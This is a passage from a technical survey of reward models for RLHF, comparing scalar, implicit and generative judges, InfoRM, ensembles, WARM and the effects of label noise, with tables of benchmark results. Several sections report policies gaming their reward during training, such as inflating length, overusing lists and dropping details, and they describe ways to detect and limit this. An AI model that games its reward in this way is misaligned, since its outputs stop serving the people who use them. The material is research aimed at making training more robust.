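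Longer responses can do worse than that, because raising the probability of one token in a position lowers the probability of others. Suppose the model gives "great" and "excellent" a 40% chance each and spreads the other 20% thinly. In the formula for implicit reward models, each pair of token positions has a coefficient that multiplies the similarity of their hidden states. In this example, the coefficient is about 0.52 if both positions contain "great", and −0.48 if one contains "great" and the other "excellent". So training on a preferred response that says "great" can lower the score of a response that says "excellent".

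One experiment used prompts that asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. Researchers trained a reward model with a scalar head and an implicit reward model to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both had perfect accuracy on those responses. On paraphrases, the scalar head still scored 100%, but the implicit model scored about 2%, which means it ranked nearly every pair backwards.

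The results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. The table shows average accuracy for six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Here, training adjusted the whole network.

| Training data | Test | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
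| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did 10 points better when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, but the researchers did not establish why. The RewardBench maths result needs some caution because the format of the solutions reveals which one is preferred. The "Yes" version of a generative model behaved like the scalar head. The scalar heads produced wider score gaps relative to the spread of their scores, which could help a policy learn faster, but the researchers didn't train policies to test this.

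*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a separate study at Meta, compared implicit rewards with scalar heads on seven base models. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit rewards were less accurate for all seven, by 5.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 10.9 points at 32 billion. But on RewardBench 2, the implicit versions of three of the smaller Qwen3 models scored higher than the scalar versions. The implicit models were trained with different software and a much lower learning rate, which may explain some of these differences.

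### Training a model to write judgements

Most developers of general-purpose generative reward models now train them with reinforcement learning. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model reads a prompt and two responses, then writes several judgements, each ending in a verdict.
2. A judgement earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't.
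3. GRPO makes the successful judgements more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

If six of eight judgements are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right, the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, both from 2025, are the best-known generative reward models. RM-R1 learns to write criteria and then judge the responses by them. DeepSeek-GRM writes critiques, derives scores from them, and can combine several judgements of the same responses.

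The reward depends only on the verdict, so every token in a judgement gets the same credit. A critique full of mistakes still gets the full reward if its verdict is correct, and a guess is correct half the time.

### Getting a graded score from verdicts

Developers can turn a judge's verdicts into a graded score by sampling 32 judgements and using the share that favour response A. Like a count of human votes, this share can fail to show how much better A is, since a good judge could favour A 32 times out of 32 whether it corrects a spelling mistake or wrong medical advice.

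Ratings give more information, but they often tie. Suppose a judge rates responses in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and over many samples its ratings average 8.2 for response A and 7.9 for response B. If it rates each response once, it will often give both an 8. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 32 ratings per response reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.125, which is small enough to detect the gap of 0.3. Averaging doesn't help if the judge gives both responses an 8 every time.

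Ties matter most when the policy is already good and most of its responses deserve similar ratings. If all 16 responses in a GRPO group get an 8, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If one gets a 9 and the rest get an 8, the higher-rated response has an advantage of 3.9, even if the extra point is due to chance in sampling. A judge that only compares pairs doesn't need ratings, but comparing all 16 responses with each other takes 120 judgements.

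Computing the score from the model's probabilities for each rating gives a continuous value without repeated sampling. The design that predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 uses this approach.

### Scalar and generative models on the same data

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained scalar and generative reward models on the same human labels. The dataset has over 40,000 pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Generative training from that model failed, so the team instead used a 49-billion-parameter model that could already reason before answering. The comparison therefore uses the same data but different base models.

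RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench tests whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Training data | RM-Bench: scalar | RM-Bench: one judgement | RM-Bench: 32 judgements | JudgeBench: scalar | JudgeBench: one judgement | JudgeBench: 32 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
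| General, science and code | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer2 (older dataset) | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

The generative models did better in nearly every comparison, but the advantage depended on the subject. With the multilingual data, a single generative judgement beat the scalar score by 9.5 points on RM-Bench's maths questions and 7.9 on code. It lost by 9.0 points on chat and by 4.9 on the hard questions, where the worse response is longer or has fancier formatting. Reasoning in text seems to help where the judge can check an answer step by step. These results give little reason to expect it to help with open-ended writing, where developers still need learned reward models most.

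Wang and colleagues estimate that one written judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, so 32 judgements would take more than 3,200 times as much. They considered this impractical for RLHF and trained policies only with scalar models, so they didn't test whether the more accurate generative models would produce better policies.

Among the reward models used to train policies, a higher RM-Bench score did not always lead to a better policy. The multilingual scalar model had the best RM-Bench score of any scalar model, but the policy trained with it improved only from 62.4 to 69.8 on Arena Hard. The English scalar model's policy reached 87.0, and an older reward model that scored just 70.7 on RM-Bench produced a policy that reached 80.7. Each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data, which may account for part of the difference.

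### Judges outside their training domains

A reward model can't check a fact it never learned without looking it up, so *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative reward model to call external tools, read what they return, and then choose between two long responses. The model earns a bonus for choosing suitable tools only if its verdict is right.

OpenReward was trained on 27,000 pairs made without human labels. A language model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without it, and the answer written with the document counted as better. On new questions made the same way, OpenReward scored 91.3%, compared with 54.2% for RM-R1. Further training on the same data raised RM-R1 to 68.0%, so the data explains just over a third of the gap.

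Two older benchmarks test whether OpenReward's training carries over to other kinds of pairs. All four models below start from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | Training pairs | PandaLM | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | 27,000 | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| RRM-7B | 420,000 | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 100,000 | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| RM-R1 | 72,000 | 72.7% | 68.3% |

OpenReward's average is 0.4 points higher than RRM-7B's, and it was trained on far less data. But each model learned from different pairs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The figure for RM-R1 also looks low. Su and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 at 86.3% on RewardBench's safety, maths and code questions, which is hard to reconcile with 68.3% overall unless the model does very badly on chat. Hu and colleagues report that OpenReward also improved results when they used it to choose between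 responses and to select training data, but they didn't use it as the reward in RLHF.

Another problem is that learning one subject can make a judge worse at another. When Su and colleagues trained a judge on maths alone, it scored 96.4% on RewardBench's maths questions. Adding code to the training data lowered this to 94.0%, and adding safety lowered it to 92.6%.

RM-OPD first trains a separate specialist model for each of maths, code and safety. A single student model then writes judgements, and the relevant specialist evaluates every token. If the specialist assigns a token a higher probability than the student did, training makes the student more likely to produce it. Otherwise, training makes the student less likely to produce it. The student therefore gets feedback on its reasoning as well as its verdict. The method also reweights the subjects, because maths judgements are so long that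 they would otherwise supply 63% of the training signal.

With each of two base models, RM-OPD beat mixed training by 1.5 to 11.5 points on four benchmarks covering the trained subjects. Results on other subjects were less consistent. On ordinary chat questions, it scored 61.0%, against 58.1% for mixed training and 59.4% for the untrained base model. It did 5.3 points better at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but 2.8 points worse at comparing two. The chat gain over the base model is very small for so much extra training. These results all measure the judge's accuracy, and the team didn't train a policy with it.

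### Learning to tell policies apart

Human preference labels are expensive, but developers can generate unlimited text from different language models. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use such text to pre-train a reward model called POLAR. It reads a prompt and two responses, and its score should be higher if the same policy wrote both. If policy A wrote $y_1$ and $y_2$, and policy B wrote $y_3$, the loss is

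$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,y_2) - r(x,y_1,y_3)\big)$$

This training teaches the model to tell policies apart, but not which one is better. To teach it that, people rank three responses from best to worst. The best becomes the reference, and the same loss trains the model to score the second-best above the worst.

To train a policy, developers supply a good reference response for each prompt, and POLAR scores the policy's response by how closely it matches the reference. The idea follows from the formula behind DPO, in which the reward measures how the desired policy differs from the starting one.

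The team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, reports that the 7-billion-parameter version reached 81.0% preference accuracy on science and technical tasks, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. Using it to train policies also raised their average scores over 20 benchmarks, from 47.4% to 56.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.5% to 70.5% for Qwen2.5-32B.

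Some of POLAR's advantage in accuracy may come from the reference response, which standard reward models don't receive. POLAR's scores also measure preference strength relative to that reference, so a response that takes a different but equally good approach could score badly. The human rankings should reduce this problem.

### A score at every token

Bradley-Terry training uses only the score at the last token of a response, and the scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. When Nikulkov cut each response in half, standard reward models ranked the halves correctly only 48–60% of the time.

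Nikulkov's method trains the score at every token to predict the final score. Writing $r_k$ for the score after $k$ tokens and $r_K$ for the final score, it adds two penalties to the usual loss:

$$a\sum_k \big(r_k - \text{fixed}(r_K)\big)^2 \;+\; b\sum_k \big(r_{k-1} - \text{fixed}(r_k)\big)^2$$

As before, training treats a "fixed" value as a constant. The first penalty compares each score with the final one, and the second compares it with the next. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so if half the responses with a certain opening end up scoring 4 and half end up scoring 0, the best score for that opening is 2.

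For example, the model scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers that had 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

| Base model | Half of each response: standard | Half of each response: new method | Full responses: standard | Full responses: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
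| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The method greatly improves scores for partial responses but barely affects scores for complete ones. It doesn't clearly improve generalisation either. Nikulkov trained models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on the other two. Accuracy on full responses rose in four of the six cases, by at most 3.7 points, and fell in two. The method also needed suitable training data to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A version trained on maths scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, while one trained on general preferences scored 23.7.

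The more practical benefit is in PPO, where the value model also predicts the final reward from a partial response. A frozen copy of the reward model can replace it, which reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The copy's predictions depend on the rest of the response resembling the training data, so they could become less accurate as the policy changes. In Nikulkov's runs, however, the policy's scores from a separate reward model did not deteriorate.

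Gemini 3 Pro also compared policies from standard PPO and the new method on 1,000 prompts, and chose each about equally often (34.3% and 33.7%). The new method's policy came from a version that trains a small add-on to the value model. This version saved the same amount of memory but no time.

### Model size

Larger reward models usually rank responses more accurately, but the gains vary. In Nikulkov's tests, standard scalar models built on Qwen3 scored 22.4 on RewardBench 2 at 0.6 billion parameters, 47.4 at 8 billion, 72.2 at 14 billion and 73.4 at 32 billion. The base model also made a difference. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, scored 67.3, about 20 points higher than the Qwen3 model of the same size. The implicit models improved much less with size, from 35.5 at 0.6 billion to 52.0 at 32 billion.

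Pre-training can also make up for a reward model's smaller size. Dou and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model beat WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters, by an average of 5.8 points in preference accuracy. The most direct evidence of how reward model size affects a trained policy is still the Nemotron-Cascade experiment, in which the largest reward model, also with 72 billion parameters, kept response length much more stable than the smallest did.

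## Which losses, regularisers and data improve generalisation?

A larger reward model uses more compute per score, and RLHF scores every response the policy writes. Developers can instead keep the model's size and basic design and change how they train it. Even with binary labels, a different loss, an extra penalty or better-chosen pairs can change how the model scores text unlike its training data.

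### Preserving what the language model already knows

A language model starts reward training with useful hidden states, but its new scalar head starts with random weights $w$. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the preferred response's hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x,y_c)} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,w$$

Early training therefore pushes the hidden states of preferred responses in a random direction and those of rejected responses in the opposite direction. This distorts the features most for text that resembles the training pairs. The head then learns to fit the distorted features, so it may fit unseen text poorly. One remedy is to train the head alone first, with the rest of the network frozen (linear probing), and then train the whole network.

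Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer in place beside the new head. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimises

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance. The team tried DPO as the text loss, with and without a reference model, and a simpler loss that just raises the probability of the preferred response. The simple loss was the cheapest and gave the most stable results. It discourages the network from discarding everything except the cues that separate winners from losers in the training set.

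The table shows pairwise accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. The prompts and responses in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench differ from those in the training data. GRM is the team's method, and its results here use the simple text loss.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (held out) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
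| 400,000 | Bradley-Terry | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Bradley-Terry | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

On both unseen datasets, GRM with a tenth of the data beat ordinary training with all of it. Freezing the network and training just a new head gave only 63.8% accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, so the features need to change somewhat.

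A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a similar pattern on RewardBench. Cutting the data to a tenth lowered the ordinary model's score from 76.3 to 68.2, but lowered the score of a GRM version with a linear head only from 79.5 to 78.3. GRM's lead over the ensemble shrank to at most half a point with the smaller Gemma model and plenty of data.

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect on policies, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. When the 7-billion-parameter GRM chose among up to 405 responses, the ground-truth score rose by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. Under PPO, the ground-truth score kept rising with GRM but soon began to fall with the baselines. However, the ground-truth model and the 7-billion-parameter reward models being tested were all built on Mistral, so the test could miss errors they share.

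### Discarding what doesn't predict the label

InfoRM takes nearly the opposite approach and limits how much information about the text reaches the score. The method dates from 2024, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend it. The reward model compresses its input $X$ into a noisy representation $S$ and computes the score from that. With $Y$ as the preference label, training aims to maximise

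$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is high when the representation predicts the label well. The second measures the information about the text that the representation contains beyond the label, which Miao and colleagues treat as irrelevant to preference. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this extra information.

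Neither quantity has a usable formula for text, so the team optimises a bound instead. For each response, the network outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ for every number in the representation, then draws the numbers from those normal distributions. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a cost for each response of

$$\beta\sum_k \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_k^2 + s_k^2 - 1 - \ln s_k^2\big)$$

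A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.8, before multiplication by $\beta$. Training therefore tends to keep a detail only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. The penalty can't remove a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses, because that bias helps predict their labels.

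Miao and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, using four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies:

| Test | Standard | InfoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 73.8% | 73.8% | 0.0 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.0% | +0.6 |
| RewardBench | 70.3% | 72.6% | +2.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.6% | 49.3% | +2.7 |
| HelpSteer | 59.3% | 61.6% | +2.2 |
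| RM-Bench | 62.6% | 63.3% | +0.7 |

InfoRM matched the standard reward model on familiar data and did better on unfamiliar data. But the gain was small on RM-Bench, a test where style can mislead. We would expect a larger gain there if its information bottleneck had removed a strong reliance on style.

The team then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare their responses. On helpfulness prompts, the Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with InfoRM won 71.1% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and lost 13.4%. Neither run had a KL penalty, so part of that gap comes from the standard model's policy hacking its reward. On harmlessness prompts, a standard reward model with a KL penalty did better than InfoRM without one for two of the four base models, including Qwen2.5-7B, where InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%.

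### Detecting hacked responses as outliers

InfoRM's compressed representation can also help developers notice reward hacking during training:

1. They run responses from the starting policy through InfoRM and record the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the representations.
2. For each new response with representation $s$, they compute its squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$.
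3. They flag the response if a distance that large would have less than a 1% chance of arising under the starting policy, assuming a normal distribution.
4. They track the share of flagged responses as training continues.

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a change is. Suppose the starting responses have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along two uncorrelated dimensions. Moving 1 unit gives a distance of 1 along the first dimension and 10 along the second.

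GPT-4 identified hacked responses using a list of common symptoms, including excessive caution, repetition and missing the point. These responses had much larger distances than normal ones for all four base models. Outliers in a standard reward model's hidden states didn't reliably correspond to hacking. The share of flagged responses rose sharply as hacking began, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

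Miao and colleagues then reduced the reward by a multiple of the distance. With this penalty, the Qwen2.5-7B policy won 33.9% and lost 27.1% of the harmlessness comparisons with the standard model and its KL penalty. The penalty depends on unusual responses being bad, but an answer much better than any the starting policy could write might also be an outlier. The evaluation would also miss any hacks that were not on GPT-4's list.

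### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different errors, disagreement between them can reveal a response that only some of them score too highly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) train five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compare three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

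In the invented example below, response A is a sound answer. One of the five reward models overrates response B because of a quirk in that model, and all five overrate response C, a long bulleted list with little substance.

| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.28 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
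| C | 0.3 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Between A and B, B ranks higher by the mean, but A ranks higher by both the minimum and the variance penalty. If C is available, it ranks highest under all three rules. The models' scores for C vary as little as their scores for A, so the variance gives no sign of a problem with C.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives real examples of both cases: an off-topic response that only one ensemble member scored positively, and a wordy reply that every member scored positively even though it didn't answer the user.

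Taking the minimum also requires the reward models' scores to have the same zero point. If one model's arbitrary offset puts its scores for a prompt 10 points below the others, the minimum will nearly always be that model's score, and the other four models will have almost no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by penalising the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair.

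Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground-truth reward and much smaller reward models to select responses or train the policy. They ran best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, ensembles ended about 30% above the average single reward model. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels, the advantage rose to about 75%. With the flipped labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance didn't.

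Under PPO, those two rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably limited the policy's improvement.

### Errors that every member shares

These results probably overstate how well ensembles work with human preferences. The only errors in Coste's labels were random flips, which each model can fit differently. Real annotators also have consistent biases, which every model in the ensemble learns.

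Suppose each of $k$ reward models has an error variance of $v$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. If quality and error are independent of each other and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a single model's score exceeds the mean is error. Averaging five models reduces that share to a sixth if their errors are independent, but only to 37.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would leave a third.

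Eisenstein and colleagues tested where the differences between ensemble members come from. They pre-trained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data for each task. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two models from different pre-training runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

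Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pre-trained separately. In a best-of-n test on summaries, a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pre-training and 90% with one whose members didn't. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with separate pre-training also led to the fewest cases in which the larger model's score fell as training continued.

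Ensembles of reward models still didn't prevent reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its responses were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length under one reward and lost their numerical details under another, which measured factual consistency. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

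The measured amount of reward hacking also depended on the judge. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the reward data, detected more of it than the T5 judge, which was trained on the same preferences.

Pre-training several language models is usually too expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their scoring heads or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. It cites earlier work in which adapters limited reward hacking better than separate heads did. Neither design is likely to catch errors that all members inherit from the base model, since shared pre-training makes the members' errors more alike.

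### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

Averaging the models' weights works here because they all start from the same pre-trained network and stay fairly close to it. Averaging two arbitrary neural networks usually gives a useless one. Ramé and colleagues observe that interpolating between the weights of two of these models gives a model at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of their accuracies. They initialise the scoring heads by linear probing. To make the models differ, they vary the data order, the training settings and the fine-tuning checkpoint that each run starts from.

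They argue that weight averaging, unlike score averaging, also reduces the memorisation of wrong labels. A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose a feature's contribution to the score is its strength in the network times its weight in the head, and both are 1 in a share $p$ of the models and 0 in the rest. Averaging the scores gives a contribution of $p$, but averaging the weights first gives $p^2$. With five models, a pattern that all of them learn keeps its full effect under either method, while one that a single model memorised shrinks to a fifth under score averaging and a twenty-fifth under weight averaging.

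In summarisation experiments, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward model. Averaging more models, up to ten, improved the results and delayed the eventual collapse. Miao and colleagues later tested WARM and an ordinary ensemble with PPO and found WARM weaker. In all 16 of their main comparisons, across four base models and four sets of prompts, InfoRM beat WARM by more than it beat an ensemble whose scores were averaged. WARM also needs shared pre-training, so it can't use the separately pre-trained models that gave Eisenstein's ensembles their advantage.

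### Scoring each response as a win or a loss

Sun and colleagues, who argue that a reward model only has to preserve order, also propose a loss that ignores which responses were paired together. It treats each preferred response as an example of a winner and each rejected response as an example of a loser:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Any standard classifier, including a decision tree, can learn to predict whether a response wins a comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning become the reward $r$. In the ideal case, $\sigma(r)$ is the response's chance of beating a typical competitor, so the rewards rank responses by their Borda count.

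However, score differences no longer have their Bradley-Terry meaning. If A and B are compared only with each other and A wins 90% of the time, the optimal scores are 2.20 and −2.20. The difference is 4.39, twice what the Bradley-Terry model gives. This doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, but it matters for methods that use the size of the difference.

Sun and colleagues compared their classification loss with Bradley-Terry in over 12,000 runs, with six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise. They conclude that classification is an effective and more flexible alternative. Their reward models took fixed embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) as input, so the experiments are weaker evidence about fine-tuning a whole network, where distorted hidden states can be a problem.

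### Comparing responses to different prompts

Neither loss requires the two responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts could make labels more reliable, because those responses usually differ more in quality. They assume that an annotator picks the better response with probability $\sigma(b\,d)$, where $d$ is the true difference in quality and $b$ measures the annotator's skill. If the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with variance $v$, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when $b^2v$ is 1, and 72.5% when it is 2.

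If average quality varies between prompts as much as it does within them, comparing responses to different prompts doubles the variance of the quality difference. Accuracy would then rise from 67.5% to 72.5% with the same annotators. Cross-prompt labels would also help determine the otherwise arbitrary offsets between prompts.

The main weakness is the assumption that annotators compare responses to different prompts as well as they compare responses to the same prompt. Comparing a poem with an answer about tax may be much harder than comparing two poems. A policy also can't choose its prompt, so labels that mostly reflect which prompts get better answers may teach the reward model little about improving an answer. In its analysis of Bradley-Terry training, the team itself recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in quality, because score differences become hard to estimate when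 one response nearly always wins.

### Wrong labels do more damage than accuracy shows

If annotation errors flip labels at random, the optimal scores still rank responses correctly as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but the score differences shrink. The table shows the optimal Bradley-Terry score difference for a clear preference and a weaker one.

| Share who prefer A | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
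|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 |

Without label errors, the difference for the clear preference is about four times as large as for the weaker one. With 30% of labels flipped, it is only twice as large. Random errors therefore remove information about preference strength, especially where preferences are clearest.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests how label noise affects reward models by swapping preference labels in HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily miss. With 30% swapped, the smaller of two reward models was still more than 61% accurate, but its score differences had shrunk steadily as more labels were swapped. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half swapped, so the model relied more on length as the labels became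 less informative.

Wrong labels also harm the policy. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped labels at random and measured the resulting policies' win rates against a policy trained by DPO on clean labels, with 50% meaning a draw. The judge was from Skywork-Reward-V2, the family of reward models that Amazon used for Rufus-Air.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
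|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

Weighting pairs by their estimated reliability more than made up for the flipped labels. Oddly, the win rate didn't fall as more labels became wrong, which suggests that the weighting helps in some way besides correcting flips. The experiment used DPO, so it doesn't show whether the same weighting would improve a separate reward model.

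### Pairs that isolate one feature

The two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways. If better answers also tend to be longer, developers can't tell from the labels how much of the preference is for length. They can separate length from quality by adding pairs whose responses differ only in the unwanted feature and labelling them as ties. A tie sets the target probability to 0.5, so the gradient pulls the score difference towards zero.

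Wu and colleagues apply a similar idea to wording, penalising the reward model during training for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. This made it more robust to paraphrasing and also to other kinds of alteration that weren't used in training. They report that using the more robust reward models for alignment also led to better outputs.

This approach needs a reliable way to change one feature and nothing else, which automatic paraphrasing doesn't always provide. Developers also have to know which features to vary, so ties are less useful against a hack that nobody has noticed yet.

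### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

Labelling the responses that the policy has started to write gives the reward model human judgements of them, which the penalties and ensembles above do not provide. It therefore lowers the coverage coefficient in Tang's bound. In Razin's experiment, reward models trained on a larger share of on-policy pairs were more accurate on the policy's responses.

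Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that labelling new data and training on it as the policy changes can make a reward model more reliable. They object that this is costly because annotation and retraining would have to continue throughout the run. They mention active learning as an alternative, in which developers look for varied responses and likely failures, then label them.

With a small labelling budget, it makes sense to include many high-scoring responses rather than choose at random, because the highest scores tend to be the most inflated. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can identify other responses to label, but it will miss those that every model overrates. People can catch these if they don't share the models' bias. If annotators also prefer unnecessary lists, for example, more of their labels will reinforce the error.

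### Which gains carried over to a policy

The evidence that a better reward model led to better responses varies between methods:

| Method | Evidence from reward model tests | Evidence from responses |
|---|---|---|
| Text-generation loss | Higher accuracy on unseen data | Best-of-n and PPO, scored by a stronger reward model |
| Information bottleneck | Higher accuracy on unseen data | PPO, judged by GPT-4, with mixed results on safety |
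| Ensembles | Higher accuracy on unseen data | Best-of-n and PPO, scored by larger reward models and PaLM 2 |
| Weight averaging | Accuracy holds up between fine-tuned models | Reinforcement learning on summarisation |
| Paraphrase penalty | More robust to altered text | Better outputs in alignment |
| Classification loss | Comparisons on fixed embeddings | No policy training |
| Cross-prompt comparisons | Theory, with experiments on fixed embeddings | No policy training |
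| On-policy labels | Higher accuracy on the policy's responses | RLOO, scored by the ground-truth reward model |

The on-policy experiment used labels collected before RLHF began. It supports starting with pairs from the policy, but doesn't show how much a developer would gain by collecting more labels during RLHF.

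## Why does high pairwise accuracy not guarantee a well-aligned model?

Pairwise accuracy gives every misranked pair the same weight, but some mistakes do far more damage than others once a policy optimises the scores. For example, ten responses to one prompt, numbered from 1 (the best) to 10 (the worst), make 45 pairs. Both reward models below get nine of those pairs wrong.

| Reward model | Responses from highest score to lowest | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-10 returns |
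|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake at the top | 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 80% | The worst response |
| Mistakes at the bottom | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 9, 8, 6, 7 | 80% | The best response |

Suppose the policy generates only four of the ten responses, drawn at random. The reward model with the mistake at the top still selects the worst response 40% of the time. The other reward model makes an error only when all four come from the bottom five, which happens about 2.4% of the time.

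### A rare mistake can be enough

A test set may not contain the mistake that matters. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses because developers optimised an imperfect reward instead of the true one.

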